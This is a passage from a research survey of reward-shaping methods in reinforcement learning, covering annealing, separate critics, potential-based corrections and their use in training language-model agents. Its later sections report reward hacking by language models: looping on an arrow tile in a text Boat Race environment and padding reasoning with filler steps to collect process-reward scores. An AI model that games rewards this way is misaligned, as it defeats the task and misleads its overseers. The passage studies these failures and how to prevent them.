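Shaping made a large difference in the Coordination Ring, a small circular kitchen in which the cooks constantly get in each other's way. It made almost none in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a largely separate work area and can make soup without much help. (The average can fall below zero in the kitchen with several recipes because a wrong combination of ingredients costs 10.)

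Each method had only three training runs, and results varied widely in some kitchens. HSP without shaping scored 41.8 in Bothway Coordination with a standard deviation of 37.0, so its apparent disadvantage there may be chance. The larger gaps in the Coordination Ring are more convincing, and they show that agents can keep the benefit of a shaping reward after it is removed. Wang and colleagues did not train agents with a permanent shaping reward, so the experiment does not show whether removing it helped.

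### Switching off an inaccurate reward

A shaping reward can also mislead an agent because the designer measures progress badly. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, studied this with a simulated robot arm that had to touch a small block. A neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres. The dense reward was

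1 − tanh(10d),

where d is the estimated distance in metres between the gripper and the block. It rises from near 0 to 1 as the gripper approaches, and the robot received the full 1 within 3 centimetres. The sparse reward was 1 for actually touching the block and 0 otherwise.

Dense2Sparse uses a stepwise schedule, training the robot on the dense reward for a fixed number of episodes and then on the sparse reward alone. To make the position estimates worse, the researchers turned the camera by 5 or 10 degrees without retraining the network. They scored the finished policies with the dense formula but used the block's true position, so a perfect score over a 200-step episode would be close to 200.

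| Camera error | Sparse reward only | Dense reward only | Dense2Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | about 165 | about 175 |
| 5 degrees | 80 | about 155 | about 175 |
| 10 degrees | 55 | about 105 | about 175 |

The robot trained with Dense2Sparse touched the block in essentially every test at all three camera angles. When the robot was trained with the sparse reward alone, its success rate fell from 95% at the first angle to 50% at the second and 33% at the third.

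With a misaligned camera, the dense reward is highest beside the block, so it encourages the robot to hold its gripper in the wrong place. The sparse reward depends on real contact, so after the switch the robot can learn to correct for the camera's error, even though it still sees the wrong position. But it needs the dense reward first to get close enough to touch the block regularly.

In a harder task, the robot had to grasp the block and lift it. It succeeded 99% of the time with Dense2Sparse, 65% with the dense reward alone and 60% with the sparse reward alone. The second stage of training still included some shaping in this task, giving the robot a reward of 1 per step for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. Because the reward increased with progress, the robot had no reason to stop at touching the block.

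Luo and colleagues ran these comparisons with three random seeds and did not vary the time of the switch. The fault they removed was measurement error, and nobody observed the robot circling or repeating a milestone to earn more reward. The result still supports annealing for a related reason, which is that only the final reward needs to be accurate, as long as the shaping reward leads the agent to roughly the right behaviour.

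### Raising the weight before lowering it

Some shaping rewards are least reliable at the start of training. In *From Connectivity to Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a two-level agent in simulated mazes and object-moving tasks. The upper level chose a nearby target every ten steps, and the lower level tried to reach it. During training, their program built a directed graph of the states the agent had visited, linking each state to those the agent had reached soon after it. A network trained on the graph predicted how easily the agent could get from one state to another, and the program turned these predictions into shaping rewards.

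At first, the graph covers only a small part of the environment and its predictions are poor. The researchers therefore used a schedule with five stages over 20,000 episodes:

1. For the first 2,000 episodes, the program built the graph but kept the shaping weight at zero.
2. From episode 2,000 to 4,000, the weight rose linearly to full strength.
3. It stayed at full strength until episode 15,000.
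4. It fell linearly to zero by episode 17,000.
5. The agent trained without the shaping reward for the last 3,000 episodes.

They added the last two stages because their shaping reward is not potential-based and can change which policy is best. In principle, the upper level could collect it repeatedly. It earned up to about 0.005 each time it chose a target that was easy to reach. Doing that forever would be worth up to about 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.99, half the reward for reaching the goal of the maze. The paper reports no agent that did this.

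The final 3,000 episodes of the five-stage schedule give the agent a long period with no distortion, which a plain linear decay across all 20,000 episodes does not, but the schedule leaves no more time to abandon a loop. With the checkpoint maze's threshold of 0.19, the exploit would stop being worthwhile at episode 16,618 under the five-stage schedule and at episode 16,177 under the plain decay.

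One experiment varied only the schedule, on a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target. Agents that received the full shaping reward from the first episode learned more slowly than the others. Agents whose shaping weight stayed high late in training finished with worse performance than those whose weight fell. This is direct evidence that both the warm-up and the decay help, but only from one task and one underlying learning method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same stage boundaries in all their main experiments. They also warn that the shaping reward may still affect exploration and the experience stored in the replay buffer after its weight reaches zero.

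Annealing made much less difference in *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained large neural networks to control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Each task was a series of subtasks, such as picking up one object after another, and a second network estimated the robot's progress. The shaping reward was the discounted change in this estimate, and its weight fell linearly during training.

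The robots began with some skill from human demonstrations. When they rarely succeed, the progress reward gives them useful guidance, but later it may distract them from finishing the whole task. With the paper's improved learning algorithm, the success rates on ten long simulated tasks were:

| Reward in addition to the one for finishing | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8% |
| Constant reward for completing subtasks | 89.4% |
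| Constant progress reward | 89.0% |
| Annealed progress reward | 89.6% |

Annealing the progress reward improved the success rate by 0.6 percentage points. That is three extra successes in 500 trials (50 on each of the ten tasks), far too few to rule out chance.

The form of the reward would suggest a small effect. The progress reward is potential-based except on the final step, where the program gives no shaping reward, so a robot that gets most of the way and then fails can keep some reward for its progress. But there was no profitable loop for annealing to remove, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploitable shaping.

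### Choosing when to stop

Researchers have ended the shaping reward anywhere from a tenth of the way through training to the end. None of these studies compared different end points for a shaping reward that agents were known to exploit, so there is no measured rule for when to end it, though the drawbacks of ending it too early or too late are clearer.

If shaping ends before the agent can reach the task reward, the agent receives almost no useful feedback and can lose the skills it had begun to learn. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 episodes, for example, has very few successes to learn from. In the Pac-Man game of Zhai and colleagues, agents rewarded for each pellet were winning about a third of their games by episode 500, so a designer could reasonably try removing the pellet reward then. At episode 50, the agents might have learned too little to continue without it.

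Harder skills need a longer decay, which may be why Bansal and colleagues took twice as many iterations to remove the dense reward in the shootout, where a kicker has to reach the ball and move it past a defender to score.

If shaping ends too late, the agent has little time to learn the real task and may first have to unlearn a lot of what it learned under shaping. It may also explore less by then, since many training programs reduce random exploration over time. Reducing exploration on the same schedule as the shaping weight is risky because the agent would be least likely to try a different route just when one becomes better.

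Setting the shaping weight to zero suddenly gives the agent the most time to train on the correct reward, but leaves it with outdated value estimates. A gradual decay gives those estimates time to adjust. The designer can still keep the decay short, as it was for the wrestlers, and follow it with a long period of training at zero.

Tying the decay to the agent's success rate instead of a fixed date can fail badly when agents exploit the shaping reward. In the maze, suppose the shaping weight is λ = 1 − p, where p is the agent's recent success rate. An agent that loops never reaches the goal, so p stays at 0 and the weight never falls from 1. The agent would have to succeed in more than 81% of its episodes, while the reward still favoured looping, before the direct route became the best policy.

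The designer can prevent this by setting a deadline after which the weight falls regardless of success. AtomicRL similarly lowers the shaping weight on a fixed schedule, though it uses the robot's success rate on each subtask to choose tasks and adjust exploration.

With any schedule, it helps to plot the task reward separately during the decay, because the combined reward can fall with the shaping weight even while the agent gets better at the task. If the success rate also drops, the designer can restore a copy of the agent saved before the decay and try a slower schedule. If the success rate was near zero throughout, slowing the decay is unlikely to help, because the agent may have been practising an exploit.

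The timing of the decay matters less if the bonus is also one-time. With a visited flag, the agent in the maze still reaches the goal after its detour, so by the time the weight falls below 0.38, it has already reached the goal many times and only has to learn to skip the detour. With the repeatable bonus, it might still have to find the goal for the first time at that point.

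## Keeping shaping apart from the task reward inside the learner

Annealing changes the reward during training, but the learner still relies on estimates and stored experience from before the change. An agent can therefore keep pursuing an exploit that the current reward no longer favours. Keeping the shaping and task rewards separate inside the learner reduces this lag and lets the shaping reward guide the agent's actions without distorting its estimate of how well it is doing the task.

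### What goes out of date when the weight changes

The critic is the part of a learner that estimates future reward. In the original maze, suppose the critic has accurate values for both routes, 49.75 for the loop and 9.51 for the direct route, when the designer cuts λ from 1 to 0. The loop is now worth nothing, but the critic's estimate falls slowly because it updates each state's value from its estimate for the next state, which is also out of date. Even if each update replaced the old estimate entirely, each move around the loop would lower the values by only 1%, so the critic would rate the loop above the direct route for at least another 165 moves. At a learning rate of 0.1, where each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, it would do so for about 3,000 moves.

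The replay buffer causes a similar delay. If the program stores only the total reward for each move, that total reflects the weight that applied when the agent made the move. Suppose the buffer holds the last 1,000 episodes, all similar, and the learner samples them evenly. After λ drops from 1 to 0, the average weight in the buffer takes 809 episodes to fall to 0.19, where the direct route becomes the better choice.

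Many learners also normalise rewards, dividing them by a running estimate of their typical size. If the program stores the normalised rewards, those from different times are no longer comparable. A reward of 10 for reaching the goal becomes 2 when the typical size is 5, and a checkpoint bonus of 1 also becomes 2 once the typical size has fallen to 0.5. Normalising the shaping reward separately avoids this mixing, but the program must apply λ after normalising. Dividing λF by its own typical size cancels λ, so the agent would receive almost the full shaping reward until λ reached zero.

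### Storing the rewards separately

The simplest way to fix the buffer is to store the task reward R and the unweighted shaping reward F separately. When the learner samples an old move, it calculates R + λF with the current λ. This removes the old weights from the buffer, though the critic still takes time to adjust when λ changes.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that no way of storing rewards solves every problem. Storing the original totals accurately records what the agent received, but trains the critic on a mixture of old objectives. Recalculating them gives the critic a single objective, but that objective changes again at the next update. A designer can instead limit weight changes to set intervals and clear the buffer each time, but this discards useful experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing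 these options. Learners that use only fresh experience avoid the buffer problem, but their critics must still track a changing reward.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025), from Chalmers University of Technology, presents a two-stage method that benefits from storing rewards separately. It addresses extra requirements that an agent can satisfy without doing the task. For example, a robot can perfectly meet a requirement to use little force by standing still. The agents therefore trained first on a base reward for the task, including any terms that helped them learn it, and then on the full reward. The buffer stored both rewards for every move, so experience from the first stage remained usable in the second.

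The program switched stages automatically once the actor, the network that chooses actions, had scored well enough according to the critic in 20 consecutive checks. The researchers tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks, with four runs per setting. It matched or beat training on the full reward from the start in almost every task. Without the first stage, some agents made little progress on tasks such as running and spinning an object, and earned most of their reward by keeping their movements small. Using two stages made little difference when the task itself required small movements, or when the agent could not learn the task under either method.

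The second stage adds requirements rather than removing shaping, so the experiment does not test recovery from a shaping exploit. A designer could reverse the order of the rewards and reuse the same buffer, but the automatic switch between stages would be unreliable. In the maze, a critic trained on the shaped reward gives the loop a high value, so the program could switch to the next stage even if the agent never reaches the goal.

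### Separate critics

A learner can also use one critic for the task reward and another for the shaping reward. If both estimate the returns of the same policy, their values add up:

Q(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) + λQ_F(s, a).

Suppose an agent loops in the maze but would continue to the goal if it started along the direct route. At the start, entering the passage has a task value of 0 and a shaping value of 49.75, while the direct route has a task value of 9.51 and a shaping value of 0. As soon as λ falls below 0.19, the combined values favour the direct route without any relearning. But once the agent's behaviour changes, both critics have to learn the values of the new policy.

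Both critics must evaluate the same future policy. Suppose instead that one learns the most task reward available from each state and the other learns the most shaping reward. At λ = 0.1, the direct route is the best policy, but an agent that adds these two values never finishes. One move from the goal, finishing has a combined value of 10. Turning back appears to be worth 14.53, because the task value is based on returning to the goal soon and the shaping value is based on going to loop at the checkpoint. One step further back, the sum is higher for moving forward, so the agent walks back and forth between the last two cells.

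Separate critics are common in work on exploration bonuses. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) used separate critics for the task reward and the bonus, with a shared network to process what the agent sees. They also describe an earlier method, Action Guidance, that trains a separate policy for each reward.

A third option is to give a single critic the current λ as an input, much as a visited flag indicates whether a bonus is still available. The critic can then learn that the loop is valuable at λ = 1 and worthless at λ = 0. If the buffer stores the shaping and task rewards separately, the program can also train the critic on each old move under several weights, including zero. The critic still has to generalise correctly to combinations of weight and situation that are rare in its training data.

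### A changing weight on a potential

A changing weight can also break the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The obvious way to anneal it is to multiply the whole shaping reward by the current weight:

λ(k)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)],

where k counts moves. Suppose the maze checkpoint has a potential of 1, and the weight drops from 1 to 0 while the agent is standing on it. The agent received 0.99 for entering, but it loses nothing when it leaves because the weight is now zero. It has kept a bonus that the formula should have taken back.

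More generally, the potential of each state the agent passes through leaves a remainder of

[λ(k − 1) − λ(k)]Φ(s),

before discounting. A falling weight therefore rewards the agent for being in states with a high potential, and a rising weight penalises it. The remedy is to pair each potential with the weight that applies when the agent is in that state:

γλ(k + 1)Φ(s′) − λ(k)Φ(s).

The agent now gains a state's weighted potential when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel except for −λ(0)Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy.

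This paired form is a case of a result that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 for potentials that change over time. Bahrpeyma explains that the potentials must stay within fixed limits in continuing tasks and must be zero at the end of each episode in episodic tasks. The program must also have each potential when the agent reaches the state. It cannot later update only the arrival term of an old move, because the move's two terms would no longer match those of the neighbouring moves. Updating both terms with the current weight is safe, because that gives ordinary potential-based shaping at that weight.

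If the weight depends on the agent's own performance, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes that performance. It does not automatically carry over to the original task.

The difference between the two forms is often small. If λ falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million moves, it changes by only 0.001 in an episode of 1,000 moves. If λ changes only between episodes, the unpaired form is correct within each episode, as long as the potential is zero at the end. The pairing matters most when λ changes sharply during an episode. Including it takes almost no extra work, but Bahrpeyma found no scheduled method in the reviewed set that used it.

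### The error in dynamic potential-based advice

The same timing problem undermined the method that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed for turning arbitrary advice into a potential. Their agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from the negative of the advice reward. If Φ were fully accurate, it would satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −(advice reward) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) would equal the advice. The designer could supply any reward, and the agent would receive it in potential form.

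This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it shifts the values of different actions by different amounts. To recover the best policy for the task, the agent has to add the potential back before choosing an action. The original proof used Φ₀, the potential at the start of training, so the agent seems to need no correction if Φ₀ is zero everywhere.

Behboudian and colleagues showed that the correction has to use the current potential, Φₜ. The initial potential is right only for the first state and action the agent encounters. As Φ changes during learning, an agent that doesn't correct for Φₜ chooses actions partly according to the advice.

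The demonstration used a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and deliberately bad advice that gave 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to converge to the best policy, even when the agents explored more, while the corrected method did converge to it.

The correction also stops good advice from helping, and in this grid it even slowed learning. Positive advice makes Φ more negative as learning continues. The correction uses the latest estimate of Φ, but the agent's values still reflect shaping rewards based on earlier, less negative estimates. The correction therefore takes away more than the shaping added and discourages the advised actions.

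### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which leaves the task reward unchanged and uses the advice only to choose actions. Let A(s, a) be the learned value of the advice. (The paper stores its negative, but the method is the same.) PIES works as follows:

1. Learn Q(s, a) from the task reward alone.
2. Learn A(s, a) from the advice reward, using the same experience.
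3. Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a), apart from occasional random exploration.
4. Start with ξ = 1 and subtract 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, where C is the number of episodes over which the advice fades.

Both value functions use Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent takes next. They therefore estimate returns for the same behaviour, which avoids the conflict that arises when two critics' estimates are based on different future behaviour.

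In the maze, the agent would still prefer the loop until ξ fell to 0.19, so PIES does not remove the exploit early in training. Its advantage is that the shaping reward never enters Q. If the agent has already learned the value of the direct route, it can switch as soon as ξ falls far enough. If it has never reached the goal, Q is zero for both routes and does not help the agent find the goal.

The researchers tried several values of C in each task and reported the best:

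| Task | Advice | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 grid | Bad | 5 | Found the best policy |
| 2-by-2 grid | Good | 50 | Slightly faster than no advice |
| 20-by-20 grid | Good | 100 | Faster than no advice |
| Cart-pole | Good | 200 | Faster than no advice |

Directly receiving a reward for moving right or down had trapped Harutyunyan and colleagues' agents in a cycle. In the larger grid, PIES learned faster with the same reward as advice, which is good evidence for keeping the advice out of the task values. But the researchers tested bad advice only in the tiny grid, and they chose a much faster decay for it. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way.

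PIES guarantees good behaviour only at the end of training, not while the advice is still active. The advice's weight must reach zero with enough training left, and the underlying learner must be able to find the best policy from the task reward. For Sarsa with a table of values, the second condition requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state while gradually reducing its random exploration and learning rate. A neural network that has no such guarantee without advice does not gain one from PIES.

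### Choosing between the task policy and the advice

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaced the fixed schedule with a choice, at the start of each episode, between following the policy based on Q and following the policy based on the advice. The program records the task return. This is a two-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs.

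Standard bandit methods assume that the average payoffs stay constant, but here both policies improve as they learn. A mediocre advice policy may beat the task policy at first, and a program that usually picks the better past performer may never give the task policy enough practice. The researchers proposed three methods to prevent this:

- Lazy PIES picks either policy with equal probability until the advice policy's average return falls below the task policy's. It then drops the advice permanently.
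- Racing PIES also picks them equally often, but it predicts their future returns and drops the advice only when its optimistic estimate is below a cautious estimate for the task policy.
- UCB-PIES picks the policy with the higher optimistic estimate of future returns, which favours policies it has tried less often.

The last two use small neural networks that can predict only steady or rising returns. They assume that a policy never gets worse with practice and that practising one policy does not affect the other. The second assumption conflicts with the purpose of the method, because the advice speeds up learning only if the task policy learns from the episodes that follow the advice.

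The researchers tested the methods in a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per move. One kind of advice led the agent to a nearer exit worth only 5. A simple bandit method kept following this advice, while UCB-PIES learned to reach the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice. Racing PIES also recovered, but later. When the advice pointed directly away from the goal, Lazy PIES rejected it almost immediately, and the other two recovered after following it briefly. All three learned faster than an unadvised agent when the advice was good.

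They also learned faster on cart-pole with a neural network and advice from a nearly fully trained agent, and UCB-PIES was the fastest. To save computation, the researchers tested only UCB-PIES in the video game Pong, where it also sped up learning.

These methods suit exploits that earn no task reward. In the maze, Lazy PIES follows the task policy in half of the episodes, so the agent does not spend all its time looping. The first time the task policy reaches the goal, its average return rises above the loop's average of zero, and the program drops the advice. This avoids the problem with a success-triggered schedule, whose weight never falls if the agent never succeeds. But comparing returns can also lead the program to drop useful advice, such as advice that brings the agent close to the goal without completing the task.

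### Learning the weights from task performance

A program can also learn how much to use each shaping reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave every state and action its own weight z(s, a), so the combined reward is

R(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a).

Learning happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy for this combined reward. At the upper level, the program adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. The weights can become negative, which reverses the shaping reward.

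The upper level has to estimate how a change in the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three ways to estimate this. Explicit mapping gives the current weights to the policy as an input, so the program can calculate how the policy responds to them. Meta-gradient learning traces how the weights affected the latest policy update, then calculates whether that effect increased the task return. The third method, an incremental version of meta-gradient learning, also tracks the influence of earlier updates.

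The tests of these methods used cart-pole, where the agent received a task reward of −1 if the pole fell and the maximum score was 200 steps. With a helpful shaping reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned, all three methods kept the shaping weights positive. The two meta-gradient methods raised them from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8 in one version of the task.

Three further tests used harmful or random shaping rewards:

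- The researchers first penalised the agent for reducing the pole's tilt. Agents that received this reward at full strength performed poorly throughout. With continuous control of the force, the meta-gradient methods reached about 180 steps, close to an agent without shaping, and explicit mapping reached about 130. The average weights became negative, which turned the penalty into useful guidance.
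- They then trained new policies with the same harmful reward, but started with the weights from the first test and kept them fixed. The agents learned faster than before and ended with better policies than agents trained without shaping.
- Finally, they used random shaping rewards between −1 and 1. Explicit mapping reached about 170 steps with continuous control. All three methods reached about 150 when the agent had a fixed set of actions, and they outperformed the methods that used the random rewards without learning weights.

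Learning was faster with a single weight for the whole task than with separate weights when the shaping was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. Separate weights were better when the researchers made the shaping helpful for one direction of lean and harmful for the other. They are therefore worthwhile mainly when the quality of the shaping varies between states.

These tests do not include a loop that stops the agent from completing the task. Cart-pole gives a failure signal whenever the pole falls, and this signal distinguishes better policies from worse ones early in training. In the maze, an agent that always loops earns no task reward, and a small change to the weight may leave it looping, in which case the upper level has no information about which way to move the weight.

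Learning from task performance also does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. None of the additive shaping methods in Bahrpeyma's comparison both adjusted the shaping according to measured performance and exactly preserved the best policies. A program could in principle do both, for example by learning a potential instead of an unrestricted weight.

### Requiring a minimum task return

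Another way to control shaping is to require the agent to do at least as well on the task as a reference policy π₀ trained without the bonus. The agent then maximises

J_R(π) + λJ_F(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π₀),

where J_R and J_F are the policy's task and shaping returns. The program can enforce this with a penalty weight μ, which rises when the agent falls below the reference and can fall when it does better. For a given μ, the problem is equivalent to using a shaping weight of

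λ/(1 + μ).

In the maze, if the reference policy takes the direct route and λ = 1, raising μ above about 4.2 makes the direct route better than the loop. The designer does not need to know this threshold, because μ keeps rising while the agent loops.

Chen and colleagues introduced EIPO, a constrained method for exploration bonuses, in 2022, and a later version extends it to hand-made heuristic rewards. EIPO increases the bonus when the agent needs to explore and reduces it otherwise. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that EIPO requires extra networks and computation and has no proof that the best policies stay the same.

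The constraint is weak when the reference policy performs poorly. If the task is so hard that an agent without shaping never reaches the goal, the reference return is zero. An agent that loops at the checkpoint then satisfies the constraint, because its task return is also zero. The method is more useful once the reference policy succeeds at least occasionally.

### Whether the weight has to reach zero

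Forbes and colleagues object that reducing shaping to zero is enough to preserve the best policies but isn't necessary. They tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, using a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Their version of PIES reduced the weight of the bonus itself to zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their performance dropped sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They finished below agents that kept the bonus throughout, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

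Subtracting the accumulated bonus at the end of an episode worked even worse, and those agents never earned any task reward. Because of discounting, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 1,000 moves earlier takes a deduction of about 23,000 at γ = 0.99. A potential on a visited flag keeps the final deduction small because it also deducts a little at each step while the flag is set.

Their alternative, ADOPS, keeps the bonus but corrects it when it would change which actions the agent prefers. Separate critics estimate each action's task return and bonus return. If an action's task value is below the policy's average in that state, ADOPS reduces the bonus where necessary to keep the action's combined value below average too. If the task value is average or better, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the combined value at least average.

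Suppose the agent in the maze usually takes the direct route, with a task value of 9.51. Entering the passage and turning back would reduce this to 9.32, so ADOPS would lower the bonus until entering no longer looked better than average. The proof that this preserves the best policies assumes that the critics are accurate and that the learner won't settle on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve.

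The critics are least accurate early in training, so the researchers also tested a version that starts with the uncorrected bonus and gradually introduces the correction. Over 20 runs, this version achieved the highest task return of any method. It clearly outperformed their version of PIES, and it outperformed the permanent uncorrected bonus by a smaller margin (p = 0.038).

This is good evidence that an agent can still need its bonus late in training, at least in a game where it rarely finds task rewards without one. It is weaker evidence against PIES, because the researchers tried only one decay rate and applied the falling weight to the reward, whereas the original PIES applies it to the choice of actions and learns the task values separately.

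## The same repairs in training language-model agents

Developers use reinforcement learning to train large language models to solve mathematics problems, fix software and operate phones and websites. The task reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer or tests the code. To guide the model earlier, developers add shaping rewards for good reasoning steps, correct formatting, suitable tool calls and milestones in long tasks. Models exploit these rewards much as the maze agent exploits its checkpoint, and developers have tried similar repairs.

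### What changes when the agent writes text

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The state therefore already records past milestones, so it does not need a visited flag. A flag can still be useful if the system shows the model only its most recent steps, because those steps may not include an early milestone.

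The discount factor is usually 1, so a language model can write pages of filler before its answer without reducing its return, unless the designer penalizes length or the model hits a limit.

Milestones are also harder to detect. Code can check whether an agent is standing on a checkpoint, but often can't determine whether a line of reasoning is sound or whether the agent has correctly diagnosed a bug. Designers therefore train a second model to score the output, or use a general-purpose language model to do so. Either can make mistakes, and the agent can learn to produce outputs that trigger them.

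### The checkpoint loop in a text gridworld

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. One of them, Boat Race, is a track with arrow tiles that give a reward each time the agent crosses them in the right direction. The intended task is to complete laps, which a hidden score measures. But an agent can also earn reward by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off.

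GPT-5-mini did this without any training on the task. In one example, it settled into a two-cell loop after step 36 and continued even after it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Its hidden score averaged 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Models of every size learned the loop. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, although the 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before they fully converged. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. The untrained models showed no such gap between the visible reward and the hidden score, so the training produced it.

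A bonus for more varied output didn't help. In another environment, the researchers gave the model its last ten moves instead of its last two, and it still learned the exploit. A longer history would probably not help in Boat Race either, because the tile gives its reward again on a return visit regardless of how much history the model has. The researchers did not try rewarding each tile once per lap or reducing the reward during training.

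### Filler steps that score well

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for a correct final answer plus scores from a process reward model, which rates each reasoning step from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be correct.

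The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of one word or an emoji. One response began with five sensible steps, each scoring above 0.9, and continued with filler such as "Step ready", which scored 0.12. The process reward model had correctly given the filler low scores, but a low score was still a positive reward. The whole response earned 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 5.

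Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

min(score − η, 0).

Good steps then get zero reward and bad steps get a negative reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for the answer covers it. These rewards add up to the first step's score, because the other scores cancel.

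Suppose a solution has four steps scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the model then adds 100 filler steps scoring 0.2 each. With η = 0.5, the totals are:

| Step reward | Four steps | With 100 filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.0 | 23.0 |
| Clip | 0 | −30.0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Clip and Delta both remove the gain from repetition without keeping a record of past steps, which the once-only rule needs. Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because Delta's step rewards add up to the first step's score, which depends on what the model writes. From any later step, the remaining return is that step's score plus the reward for the answer. The model can therefore still favour a step that scores well over one that helps more, although it can't gain by adding steps. Under Clip, a model can avoid a penalty by leaving out a useful step that might score badly.

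The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The raw-score result is from the first pass through the training questions, because performance got much worse after that.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% |
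| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The repairs stopped the collapse, but the step scores then improved accuracy little, if at all. Across six models, training with the step scores and both repairs changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding only the correct answer. Two common precautions, penalising each extra step and averaging the scores, could still favour repetitive solutions in tests.

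A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition and padding. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step rewards failed on both datasets with all three model sizes tested, despite several ways of dividing responses into steps and scoring them, including rules and language-model judges.

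*ExpRL* (2026) describes the opposite distortion. Its training program split each response into steps wherever the model wrote a heading marker. When the researchers combined step rewards with a penalty related to length, the model wrote many responses with one marker or none. Without the length penalty, the number of steps stayed much more varied. The model controls where its steps begin and how many there are, unlike an agent in a maze, where the designer places the checkpoints.

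### Shifting weight from format to correctness

A model that calls external tools, such as a search engine or calendar, has to write each call in an exact format. *ToolRL* (2025) rewards correct formatting separately from choosing the right call. According to *SAW* (2026), the format reward is 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. Part of the correctness reward is the number of tools that appear in both the model's answer and the reference answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference uses tools A and B and the model calls A and C, this part is 1/3. Calling A five times doesn't raise it, because the formula counts each tool once.

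The format reward leaves no loop to exploit, since a model gets it at most once per turn. But a model can earn it with a perfectly formatted call to the wrong tool. The ToolRL researchers therefore tried two schedules that began with more emphasis on format and then shifted towards correctness:

- The abrupt schedule cut the correctness reward to a third of its normal size for an initial period. It then restored that reward and halved the format reward.
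- The gradual schedule started both rewards at the same scale, then lowered the format reward and raised the correctness reward to their normal sizes.

The gradual shift worked better than the abrupt one. It resembles the cross-fade used in annealing, except that the format reward never reaches zero. The result concerns the order in which a model learns two useful skills, so it provides little evidence about how to end an exploit.

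Later systems have kept the two-part reward. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses it to train a model with roughly a hundred billion parameters, and SAW changes the reward weights according to the stage of training.

### ADMIRE: milestones for phone-using agents

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, introduced ADMIRE, a method for training agents that operate Android phones. The agent sees a screenshot and a text history of its actions, and has up to 20 steps to complete a task such as adding a contact. ADMIRE generates and rewards milestones as follows:

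1. When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o condenses the run into a short, ordered list of essential actions, such as clicking the search button.
2. If a later successful run reveals a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.
3. During each run, a pointer marks the next milestone. A small language model measures how closely the description of the agent's current action matches it.
4. If the similarity exceeds 0.75, the step earns a reward equal to the similarity and the pointer moves to the next milestone.

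The agent can get milestone rewards for a task only after completing it once, so the method doesn't help with the first success. After 100 rounds of training, 83.8% of tasks had milestones, and by the end 92.7% did.

On 500 human-labelled pairs of actions and milestones, the matching was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds, compared with 85.4% and 780 seconds for GPT-4o. It compares only text, so an action that failed on the screen could still count as a match.

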